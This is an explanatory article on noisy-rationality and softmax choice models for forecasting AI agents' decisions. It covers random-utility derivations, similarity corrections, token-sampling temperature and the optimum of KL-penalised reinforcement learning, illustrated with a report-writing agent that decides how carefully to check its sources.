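# Noisy-Rationality Models for Predicting the Choices of AI Agents

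## What a noisy-rationality model is

A noisy-rationality model predicts what an agent will do by assuming that the agent pursues its goals imperfectly. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. The modeller supplies a goal and a list of available actions, and the model returns a probability for each action. These models differ in the kind of imperfection they assume, such as randomness in otherwise sound decisions or a limit on how far ahead the agent looks. Psychologists and economists developed them to describe people, and researchers now also fit them to AI systems that act for their users.

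### The forecasting problem

Suppose an AI agent is preparing a report and must decide how carefully to check its sources. It has three options, each with a value, which is a number that measures how well the option serves the agent's goal. Economists call this number utility, and machine learning researchers usually call it reward when the agent earns it step by step. Part of the value comes immediately, from time saved, and part comes later, when someone relies on the report.

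| Option | Immediate value | Later value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: check every source | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| B: check a sample | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| C: skip the checks | 6 | −2 | 4 |

The numbers are illustrative. Skipping the checks saves the most time now but does damage later, while checking everything is slow but brings benefits later. A perfect optimiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest total, picks A.

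Predicting that the agent will take the best option means assigning probability 1 to A and 0 to B and C. Suppose a log of fifty reports shows A forty-nine times and B once. Statisticians score a model by its likelihood, the product of the probabilities it assigned to the actions the agent actually took. The single zero makes the whole product zero, despite the forty-nine correct predictions. James Bland gives this as one of the reasons for using probabilistic choice rules in the textbook chapter *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*. An analyst could keep the optimiser model by supposing that B was worth more than A on that one occasion, but this treats a slip as a change of goal. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) warn against this step when the agent is a language model, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*.

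Their own data show how much this assumption can hurt predictions. Three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. The likelihood score of a nearly deterministic optimiser fell sharply whenever a language model took an action other than the one it predicted. On the cruder measure of how often it predicted the action taken, the optimiser did worse than a noisy model fitted in a different game in most comparisons, but better in a few. So the optimiser can be fairly good at guessing the most likely action and still give very bad probabilities.

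Human choices raise the same difficulty. Bhatia and Loomes (2017) note in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* that people sometimes answer differently when they meet the same choice problem twice within a short time. Some departures from the optimum are also too common to dismiss as slips. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass the pot to the other player. Reasoning backwards from the last round implies that the first player should end the game immediately. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) report in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that fewer than 10 per cent do so in laboratory experiments. They conclude that game theory needs a statistical form that gives every outcome a positive probability.

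Giving every option a positive probability is easy but of little use on its own. A model that gives A, B and C a third each does this, but it ignores the goal. A model with unrestricted noise also predicts little. Goeree and colleagues discuss a 2008 critique by Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, who showed that a very general noisy model of play in games can fit any behaviour if the random errors may follow a different pattern for each option. The reply to this critique is that applied work assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every option. With two options, such a model implies that the agent takes the better one at least half the time, and data can contradict that. The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on what it assumes about the noise.

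### Two origins

Cognitive scientists arrived at these models by asking how people read one another's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, began with the principle of rationality, the expectation that agents choose efficient means to their ends given what they believe. They made it probabilistic with the softmax rule, under which an option's probability is proportional to exp(β × value), where the rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in value. This gives the probability of each action for a given goal. Bayes' rule then works backwards from observed actions to the probable goal, a procedure known as inverse planning (inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version). Where the goal is uncertain, the forecast averages over the candidates:

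P(next action | past actions) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | past actions), summed over goals.

In one experiment, sixteen people watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. When a dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, people discounted the goal that lay straight through the gap, and so did the model. But the experiment tested how observers interpret behaviour. The experimenters designed the dots' paths, so the model's close match with people's judgements is little evidence of how real agents choose.

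Economists arrived at the softmax rule through research on how people choose. Goeree and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologists Thurstone, in 1927, and Luce, in 1959, whose work drew on experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds. Choices tended to follow the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small. Luce's simplest rule made the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total intensity. Economists replaced intensities with expected payoffs, but the rule then breaks down for negative payoffs, and its predictions change if the same constant is added to every payoff. Using exponentials of the payoffs fixes both problems and gives the softmax rule, which economists call logit. McFadden applied it to individual decisions such as the choice of a commuting route, and McKelvey and Palfrey extended it to games in 1995.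 It appealed to behavioural economists because it makes a mistake less likely the more payoff it loses.

### Valuation and choice rule

Any noisy-rationality model can be divided into two parts. The valuation is how the agent works out the values of its options, and the choice rule is the formula that turns those values into the probability of choosing each option. An agent that misjudges the later damage from skipping the checks has a faulty valuation, while one that gets all three totals right but still sometimes takes B has a noisy choice rule.

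The softmax rule changes how reliably an agent picks its best option and leaves its values unchanged. Choices run from uniformly random at β = 0 to perfect optimisation as β goes to infinity. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) likewise separates what an agent believes and wants from how reliably its choices follow from those beliefs and wants. The softmax rule is also called Luce choice, multinomial logit and Boltzmann rationality, among other names, and in game theory β is written as λ. A tremble is a different choice rule, in which the agent picks at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the best option.

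Quantal response applies a noisy choice rule to games, where the value of an action depends on what the other players do. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses noisily but picks better actions more often, and values each action according to how the others actually play, mistakes included. Noise therefore affects the players' valuations as well as their choices.

A bounded planner differs in how it values its options. Its search is limited, for example to a few steps ahead, so it may act on wrong values. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that a softmax rule over the true values cannot represent such a planner. The rule gives the same probabilities for an easy maze and a hard one whenever the payoffs are equal, although an agent with limited search may solve only the easy one.

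Systematic errors, which recur whenever the same situation recurs, are harder to assign to the valuation or the choice rule. Most belong to the valuation. For example, an agent that always underrates later harms will err in the same direction every time. But Abels and colleagues also include a tendency to repeat the previous action, which belongs to the choice rule because it raises that action's probability without changing its value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, observe that repeated suboptimal actions cause errors in any inference that assumes noisy rationality. Such inference assumes independent mistakes, which tend to average out over many choices, so a systematic error of either kind can look like a preference.

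A model can combine several of these forms. Abels and colleagues fitted one with five behavioural parameters. Two concern valuation: a discount on future consequences and the probability that the agent considers only the current step. The other three concern choice: the softmax precision β, the repetition tendency and a rate of random lapses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) describes flawed demonstrators similarly, with one parameter for errors in estimating reward and another for precision in selecting actions. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) adds an earlier stage, in which the agent forms beliefs from what it observes. In the two-part scheme, a false belief counts as a fault of valuation because it changes what the agent expects from each option.

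Randomness can enter through the decision-maker's preferences or through the choice rule, and confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. Bhatia and Loomes consider a choice between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Their hypothetical decision-maker values x dollars at x^α, where α varies from trial to trial, uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. The sure sum has the higher value whenever α is below 1, which is 60 per cent of the time. But if choices then follow a softmax rule with β = 1, the decision-maker takes the gamble 53 per cent of the time, because the gamble's advantage when α is high is much larger than its disadvantage when α is low. An analyst who put all the noise in the choice rule would mistake a mostly cautious decision-maker for a risk-seeker. Noise can also enter elsewhere. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) adds it to the response itself,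 the amount at which a person switches from one option to the other, whereas many analyses add it to utility.

The model's two parts, the values and the rule, are a way of organising observed choices, and they do not commit the modeller to a view of the agent's inner workings. Abels and colleagues stress that imperfect reasoning can produce a softmax pattern in a system that neither computes the values nor applies the rule.

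### Language-model agents and their policies

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly. It carries out the actions that the model's text specifies, such as a web search or a file edit, and feeds the results back into the model's input. The model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always draws the highest-scoring token, and at very high temperatures all tokens are about equally likely.

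A language model converts its token scores into probabilities with a softmax formula. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this formula can be read as a noisy choice among tokens, with the scores as values and the temperature as the scale of the noise. But a noisy-rationality model of an agent describes choices among actions, and its values measure success at a goal, so sampling temperature is not the same as 1/β. Abels and colleagues ran all their models at a sampling temperature of 0.6 and used the models' choices to estimate β separately.

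A forecaster wants to know an agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Sometimes an experimenter can calculate these probabilities directly. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), each agent has to choose a name from a short list, and the prompt forces the choice to appear at a fixed position in the output. The experimenters convert the scores of the permitted names at that position into probabilities. This method doesn't work for the report-writing agent, because checking every source means producing many tokens over many steps. An observer would normally have to estimate the probability of A from repeated runs.

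### Forecasting and intervening

A user who has watched enough of those runs will know how often the agent takes each option. While conditions stay the same, these frequencies predict its choices adequately, and it hardly matters whether the agent skips checks because of random slips, short-sighted planning or a mistaken idea of how serious errors are. The cause starts to matter when the user wants the agent to check more often. Jarrett and colleagues, using terms from decision analysis, distinguish descriptive work, which sets out how an agent behaves, from prescriptive work, which tries to improve that behaviour and depends on a good account of the agent's imperfections.

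In an example from Jacob and colleagues, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. A helper who knows that the agent's search is limited could tell it at the outset to move right. The same hint would not help an agent that preferred the blue star. For the report-writing agent, the user might raise the reward for full checking, point out the later consequences of errors, or have a second system review the work. These measures act on different parts of the decision, and two models that fit the same log equally well can make different predictions about which measures will work.

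## The softmax rule and its rivals for a single choice

The softmax rule gives option i the probability

P(i) = exp(β × V(i)) / Σ exp(β × V(j)), summed over all available options j,

where V(i) is the value of option i. The numerator is the option's weight, and dividing by the sum of all the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. The report-writing agent's three options are worth 10, 9 and 4. At β = 1, B's weight is 0.37 times A's, and C's is 0.0025 times A's. The rule therefore predicts A (check every source) 73 per cent of the time, B (check a sample) 27 per cent and C (skip the checks) 0.18 per cent.

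### Three derivations

Researchers have derived this formula from several starting points. Three are useful to know because each rests on a different assumption and gives β a different meaning.

Luce's choice axiom of 1959 holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If an agent picks A 2.7 times as often as B when those are the only options, it still does so after C is added. Each option therefore has a fixed weight, equal to its odds against a chosen reference option. In any menu, an option's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on offer. The axiom does not specify how the weights depend on the options' values. To get exponentials, the modeller must also assume that adding the same amount to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Breitmoser (2021), in *An axiomatic foundation of conditional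 logit*, lists this among four conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for the softmax form, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen. The other three are Luce's condition and the requirements that neither presentation nor context affects the choice.

The random-utility derivation assumes that the agent always takes the option that looks best at the moment, but that how good an option looks varies from one occasion to the next. On each occasion, every option's value gets a fresh random term, and the agent takes the option with the highest sum. The choice probabilities then depend on how these terms are distributed. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) reports that if the terms are independent and share one distribution, the choices obey Luce's axiom only when that distribution is the extreme-value distribution. Its cumulative probability is exp(−exp(−y)),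 and statisticians now usually call it the Gumbel distribution. In this derivation, β is the inverse of the noise's scale, so noisier valuations mean a lower β.

The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) treats the random term as the part of an option's utility that the researcher does not know, so the agent's choices need not be random. McFadden adds that one person whose tastes vary from choice to choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes. A good softmax fit to pooled data therefore does not prove that any single agent chooses at random.

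The third derivation treats imprecise choice as a way of saving effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that must pick a direction of flight before it could possibly compare every path. They assume that a decision-maker starts from default probabilities d(i) and pays a cost for moving away from them. It chooses the probabilities p(i) that maximise

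Σ p(i) × V(i) − (1/β) × Σ p(i) × log(p(i)/d(i)).

The first sum is the expected value. The second, the relative entropy, measures how much information it takes to turn the default into the final choice, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of information. The logarithm follows from their assumptions about the penalty: it depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable events. The solution is p(i) ∝ d(i) × exp(β × V(i)). When the default is uniform, this is the softmax rule. The weighted form also describes the result of some methods for training language models.

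The running example shows why such an agent does not always choose the best option. Suppose that the default is a probability of one third for each option and β = 1. Staying with the default yields an expected value of 7.67 with no information penalty. Always choosing A yields 10, but the penalty of 1.10 leaves 8.90. The softmax probabilities yield 9.72 with a penalty of 0.50, which leaves 9.22, the best attainable result. The weak point of this derivation is its measure of effort. It does not imply that an agent whose effort depends on how many steps ahead it searches will follow the softmax rule.

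### How the forecast depends on β and the values

Dividing one option's probability by another's removes the sum and leaves

P(A)/P(B) = exp(β × (V(A) − V(B))).

The forecast depends only on differences in value, so options worth 110, 109 and 104 would give the same forecast as the original three. But doubling every value doubles the differences, which has the same effect as doubling β. β therefore has units of one over value. If an analyst measures value in hours saved and finds β = 1 per hour, measuring it in minutes gives β = 1/60 per minute for the same behaviour. A β from one task is not comparable with a β from another unless the two tasks share a scale. Helzner fixes the worst consequence at 0 and the best at 1, and even then compares β only within a single experimental design.

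The exponential makes a mistake rarer the more value it loses. At β = 1, each extra unit of lost value divides the odds of a mistake by about 2.7. B loses one unit compared with A and C loses six, so B is about 148 times as likely as C. The table shows the forecast at several values of β, with a tremble added for comparison.

| Choice rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
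| Softmax, β = 0.27 | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.18% |
| Softmax, β = 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.0005% |
| Tremble, random 40.5% of the time | 73% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

A's probability rises steadily with β, but B's rises and then falls. Helzner proves that raising β makes an option more likely as long as its value exceeds the average value of the agent's current choices. At low β the agent often takes C, which pulls that average below B's value of 9, so B becomes more likely as C becomes less likely. Once C is rare, raising β further makes B less likely and A more likely. Making a very erratic agent somewhat more precise may therefore lead it to choose the second-best option more often.

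At any finite β, the softmax rule gives every option a nonzero probability. A language model's softmax over tokens has the same property. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, each model received an instruction to reply with only A or B, but Llama 3.1 70B still gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens.

Small probabilities can also add up. Suppose the agent could skip the checks in a thousand ways, each worth 4. At β = 1, A's probability would fall to 26 per cent, and the thousand bad options would have a combined probability of 64 per cent. An agent that acts by writing text or code has a very large number of possible actions, so a forecast of its choice depends heavily on which actions the modeller lists.

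### Trembles and probit noise

Under a tremble, the size of a mistake has no effect on how often the agent makes it. If the agent picks uniformly at random among the three options a share ε of the time, it takes A with probability 1 − ε + ε/3. Matching the softmax figure of 73 per cent for A requires ε = 0.405. The agent then takes B and C 13.5 per cent of the time each.

The two rules give A the same probability, but the tremble rule makes C about 75 times as likely as the softmax rule does. Over a thousand reports, the softmax rule predicts that the agent will skip the checks on about two of them, and the tremble rule predicts 135. Rules that agree on common actions can disagree widely on rare ones, and in this example the rare action, skipping the checks, causes the damage.

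To tell the rules apart, an analyst needs to record which mistakes the agent makes, not only how often it checks every source, because the softmax rule predicts 148 Bs for every C and the tremble predicts equal numbers. Reliable agents make few mistakes, so they provide little of this evidence. If an agent takes A 98 per cent of the time, as in the log of fifty reports, a tremble matched to that figure gives C a probability of 1 per cent, while a matched softmax rule gives it less than one in ten billion. The log contains only one mistake, which is far too little evidence to support either probability.

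Modellers can also combine the rules. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared several accounts of noise using data from 92 people, who each faced 90 choices between pairs of risky options. The best-fitting model let people's preferences vary from choice to choice and added a tremble. The trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, so a tremble rate measured early would have overstated how often people made mistakes later.

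Even a small rate of random lapses can account for most of a rare action's predicted probability. If the report-writing agent follows the softmax rule at β = 1 but picks at random 1 per cent of the time, A's probability falls only from 73.0 to 72.6 per cent, while C's nearly triples, from 0.18 to 0.51 per cent. At a higher β, almost every choice of C would come from a lapse, and C's value would barely affect how often the agent chose it.

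Probit noise departs from the softmax rule in the opposite direction, making serious mistakes rarer. It still adds a random term to each option's utility, but draws the terms from a normal distribution, as Thurstone did. Large errors are less common under that distribution than under the extreme-value distribution behind softmax. Suppose a modeller scales the noise so that A beats B equally often under both rules when those are the only two options. In a choice between only A and C, softmax at β = 1 then predicts C about once in 400 choices, and probit predicts it about once in 9,000. Softmax is more common partly because probit has no comparably simple formula for the odds.

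### Options that resemble one another

Luce's axiom is better known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Debreu objected in 1960 that the resulting rule gives similar options too much combined probability. Rodríguez's lecture notes give the standard illustration. Half of a town's commuters take the train and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. One would expect the bus passengers to divide between the two buses and the train to keep its half. But the axiom keeps the odds between the train and the red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally good, so the rule predicts that the train and each bus will get a third of the commuters.

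The same thing happens when the options are pieces of text. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers three messages, each a guess at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". With only the first two available, the softmax rule gives each a probability of one half. Adding "feline" lowers the probability of "dog" to one third, even though "feline" means the same as "cat". Most sentences have many paraphrases, so this is a practical problem for anyone modelling an agent that chooses what to write.

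In the running example, suppose that option B comes in four versions, each worth 9, that check nearly the same sample of sources. At β = 1, the softmax rule cuts the probability of A from 73 to 40 per cent and gives the four versions almost 60 per cent between them, although the agent's goal has not changed and it has gained no substantially new option.

The simpler rivals do not solve the problem. McFadden points out that it affects any rule that depends only on the options' average values, including probit with independent noise. The tremble has a milder form of it, because picking at random from six options rather than three lowers A's probability to 66 per cent. One remedy is to correlate the random terms of similar options, so that all four versions of B look good or bad on the same occasion. McFadden thought this the most promising approach, but in 1976 the calculation was impractical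 with more than four options. In Ortega and Braun's formula, the four versions can instead share the one-third default probability that B had on its own, which returns A to 73 per cent.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, developed a repair for robots that need to predict how people will move. It starts from a rule by Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it, so that identical options share one weight. LESS extends this to options that are merely similar. It divides each option's softmax weight by its total similarity to everything on the menu, including itself:

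P(i) ∝ exp(β × V(i)) / Σ similarity(i, j), summed over all available options j.

If exact copies have similarity 1 and unrelated options have similarity 0, each of four identical versions of B has a total similarity of 4, counting itself, and keeps a quarter of its weight, so A's probability returns to 73 per cent. If the versions have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, each total is 2.5 and A's probability is 63 per cent.

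Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by asking people recruited online to choose a route round an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A second group saw the same grid with two more good routes on the right. Using the preference measured in the first group, the softmax rule predicted that 23 per cent would now go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Because the second group had only 37 people, the result counts against plain softmax but does not establish LESS. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

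To use LESS, the modeller must also decide which features make two options similar and how far the similarity extends, and LESS doesn't always improve on softmax. In another experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm, and the researchers inferred each person's preferences several times, using a different random sample of alternative movements each time. In two of the three tasks, LESS gave more consistent results than softmax when the researchers used one demonstration at a time. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, softmax was more consistent.

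Language models also break the independence condition when no option is a copy of another. In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios for *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, then added a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. Independence requires the odds between the original two to stay the same. An index of 1 means that they did, and on a single menu an index of 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three. The average index ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503. The softmax formula inside a language model does not prevent this, because a longer menu is a different prompt and the model computes new scores for it.

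The index falls further when a model's choices are sharper, so part of the gap between Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B may reflect precision. Of the seven open-weight models, Gemma had the sharpest choices and Llama the least sharp. The models' rankings of the portfolios were also more stable than the odds. Buchanan and Foster suspect a bias towards particular positions in the list. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one label. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had this bias in full and still scored 0.802 for independence, so position cannot be the whole explanation. All these choices were single-token answers given without prior reasoning, and an agent that compares its options at length may behave differently.

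### Noise at each action and noise over whole plans

Most agents take many steps to finish a task, so the modeller has to decide where the noise enters. Under action noise, the agent applies the softmax rule at every step and values each action by what can follow it. Cundy and Filan (2018) describe two versions in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, the agent values an action as if it will act perfectly afterwards, while in the second it allows for its own later mistakes. An action that leads to a choice between outcomes worth 10 and 9 is therefore worth 10 in the first version and, at β = 1, 9.73 in the second.

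Under plan noise, the agent applies the rule once, to complete sequences of actions, so the probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe this as the most common way to model people as noisily rational.

Assuming action noise rather than plan noise can reverse a forecast. Suppose one first move leads to a single plan worth 10, and the other leads to ten plans worth 9 each. Under action noise, the agent compares a move worth 10 with a move worth 9, and at β = 1 it chooses the better move 73 per cent of the time. Whether the agent allows for later mistakes does not matter here, because all ten plans are worth the same. Under plan noise, the agent chooses among all eleven plans. Each of the ten has 0.37 times the weight of the best plan, but together they have 3.7 times its weight, so the agent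 makes the move towards the best plan only 21 per cent of the time.

Plan noise favours moves that leave many ways to proceed. Ten equally good plans add log(10)/β to the value of the move that leads to them. At β = 1 this adds 2.3, which raises the second move from 9 to 11.3, above the first. The added value shrinks as β grows, and above β = 2.3 the move towards the best plan becomes the more likely choice again.

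The bonus is reasonable only if the plans are really different. If the ten plans are near copies, the red and blue bus problem returns, and the similarity weighting in LESS brings the probability of the first move back to 73 per cent. An analyst can create such copies by accident. Suppose a report has five sources. The agent can check all five in 120 different orders, or two of them in 20 ways if order counts. A plan-noise model that treats every order as a separate plan gives full checking a probability of 94 per cent, compared with 73 per cent if each level of checking is counted once.

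The agent's design can help in choosing between plan noise and action noise. Plan noise better describes a program that drafts several complete plans and then picks one, and action noise better describes one that decides what to do after each search result. Many agents do some of both, so it helps to check whether a forecast holds under either model.

Both forms still treat repeated choices as independent draws. Laidlaw and Dragan imagine a person who can walk to work by three routes, worth 4, 5 and 1. At β = 1, the softmax rule gives the best route a probability of 72 per cent. Even if the person takes the second-best route four days running, a one-in-200 event under the rule, the forecast for the fifth day is still 72 per cent for the best route. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that noise alone cannot explain all the ways people fall short of the best choice,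 and that inferring what they want requires richer models of their limits.

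## Where the randomness in an AI agent comes from

A softmax rule can fit an agent's choices even if the agent never applies the rule to the values of its actions. Researchers who study people have to judge from behaviour alone whether people apply it. Researchers can inspect the program of a language-model agent, but the softmax in it assigns probabilities to tokens rather than actions.

### Token sampling as random utility

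At each step, the program gives token i the probability

P(i) = exp(score(i) / temperature) / Σ exp(score(j) / temperature), summed over the whole vocabulary.

Buchanan and Foster prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this formula is equivalent to the random-utility model behind the softmax rule, with the scores as values and the Gumbel noise multiplied by the temperature. We can calculate how often token i wins by holding its random term fixed, multiplying together the probabilities that each rival's score plus noise is lower than i's, and averaging over all the values i's term could take, which gives the formula above.

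An economist who studies commuters has to estimate how much they value each route and assume a distribution for the noise. With an open-weight language model, an analyst can read the scores directly and knows the distribution of the noise, because the sampling software produces it. The equivalence holds only if the program samples from the full vocabulary. Many systems first discard the least likely tokens, giving them a probability of exactly zero.

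The equivalence holds for any scores, even those of an untrained network, so it does not imply that a token's score measures how well the token serves a goal. Buchanan and Foster separately assume that, within a prompt, a token's score equals κ times its value for the goal, plus a constant that is the same for every token. κ is therefore the increase in score per unit of value. Under this assumption, β = κ / temperature.

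Their estimates show how much β can vary while the temperature stays the same. In the portfolio task, an option's value was its expected return in percentage points minus a penalty for risk, and every model ran at temperature 1. They estimated κ at 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B, so one extra unit of value multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 4.4 for Gemma and by only 1.04 for Llama. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the choice odds implied by a chosen attitude to risk, κ rose to 1.001 in one version and 0.719 in another, about 26 and 18 times the original estimate.

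The scores also included the models' bias towards particular positions in the list. The researchers showed each menu twice, with the portfolios swapped, and took half the difference between the two score gaps, which cancels the position bias and leaves the difference in value. But an agent at work usually sees a menu only once, so position still affects its choice.

### Choices that follow reasoning

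In these experiments the model's first token was its choice. Most agents write out some reasoning before they act, so the probability of an action is an average over everything the agent might have written:

P(action) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(action | reasoning), summed over all possible reasoning texts.

By the time the agent names its choice, the scores mostly reflect what it has just written. If the text ends "so a sample is enough", the agent will almost certainly choose option B next, even if A is worth more. The randomness came earlier, when the agent drew the words that led to this conclusion.

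Lowering the temperature can therefore change which action the agent is most likely to choose, which raising β never does. Suppose that each opening and each choice is a single token, and that at a temperature of 1 the report-writing agent starts its analysis with the time available in 60 per cent of runs and with the risk of errors in the other 40 per cent. After the first opening, it chooses A (check every source) 40 per cent of the time and B (check a sample) 60 per cent. After the second, it chooses A 99 per cent of the time. Overall, it chooses A 64 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of A falls to 52 per cent. At 0, the agent always starts with the time available and always chooses B. An analyst who treated temperature as 1/β would wrongly predict that the agent always chooses A at a temperature of 0.

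### What training with a penalty aims for

A second softmax appears in training. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then often use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Many add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty helps preserve fluent language and discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

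Let ref(y) be the reference model's probability of output y, p(y) the trained model's probability, r(y) the reward and w the weight of the penalty. Training aims for the probabilities that maximise

Σ p(y) × r(y) − w × Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/ref(y)).

This is Ortega and Braun's trade-off between value and effort, with the reference model as the default and w in place of 1/β. (Machine learning papers often write the penalty weight itself as β.)

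Adding a little probability to output y changes this total at the rate r(y) − w × (log(p(y)/ref(y)) + 1). At the optimum, the rate must be the same for every output. Otherwise, moving probability from an output with a low rate to one with a high rate would increase the total. So log(p(y)/ref(y)) equals r(y)/w plus a constant, which gives

p(y) ∝ ref(y) × exp(r(y) / w).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation, and *Advantage Matching* (2026) adds that the optimum is unique. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Unless the reference model gives every output the same probability, the trained model keeps some of the reference model's tendencies.

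Suppose the reference model skips the checks in 80 per cent of reports, checks a sample in 18 per cent and checks every source in 2 per cent. As in the running example, the total rewards are 10 for A, 9 for B and 4 for C.

| Model | A: check every source | B: check a sample | C: skip the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Optimum, w = 5 | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Optimum, w = 1 | 23% | 75% | 2% |
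| Optimum, w = 0.25 | 86% | 14% | under 0.001% |

At w = 1, training nearly eliminates skipping, but the agent still chooses B more than three times as often as A. The reference model chose B nine times as often as A, and A's extra unit of reward improves A's odds by a factor of only 2.7. A would have to earn 2.2 units more than B to be chosen as often. An analyst who fitted a plain softmax rule with β = 1 to this agent's choices would conclude that B was worth 1.2 units more than A, when B earns 1 unit less.

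A lower sampling temperature makes this worse. If the agent states its choice in a single token, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of B from 75 to 92 per cent, and at 0 the agent always chooses B. Lowering the temperature strengthens the influence of habit as well as reward, whereas reducing the penalty weight strengthens only the influence of reward.

The formula also explains why a trained model can be almost deterministic before anyone lowers the temperature. With a penalty weight of w = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Two answers that earn the same reward keep the odds they had in the reference model, so if that model favoured one of two equally correct answers by nine to one, the trained model does too, whatever the penalty weight. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed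 to Mode Collapse* that with weak penalties and equal rewards, both common settings, the optimum itself tends to concentrate on few outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward with no penalty pushes a model towards a single outcome.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for the complete run of an agent that takes many steps, with the total reward in the exponent. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a step-by-step version, in which an action's probability depends on its long-run value after subtracting future penalties. The formula for complete runs is a form of plan noise, but having many near copies does not automatically make a kind of plan more likely, because the copies share the probability that the reference model gives to that kind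 of plan.

### Why real training can miss the optimum

The formula describes the end point of perfect training. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of updates, and because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, it may be unable to match the ideal probabilities for all of them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had drifted a set distance from the reference.

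The penalty is also hard to compute exactly, because the calculation would have to cover every possible text, so training programs estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of doing this, placing each of two standard estimators either in the reward or directly in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. When a model learns from its own fresh outputs, only one of the four adjusts the network in the correct direction on average. Another has an average effect of zero, so even a heavily weighted penalty does not systematically restrain the model.

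Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The combination with no average effect made training unstable at several penalty weights, and a third combination made it collapse. The fourth, used in the popular training method GRPO, was stable but does not optimise the intended objective. The correct combination produced models that performed better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes similar errors in several open-source projects. A forecaster therefore cannot simply use the inverse of a developer's published penalty weight as the finished agent's β.

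### Measuring β at different temperatures

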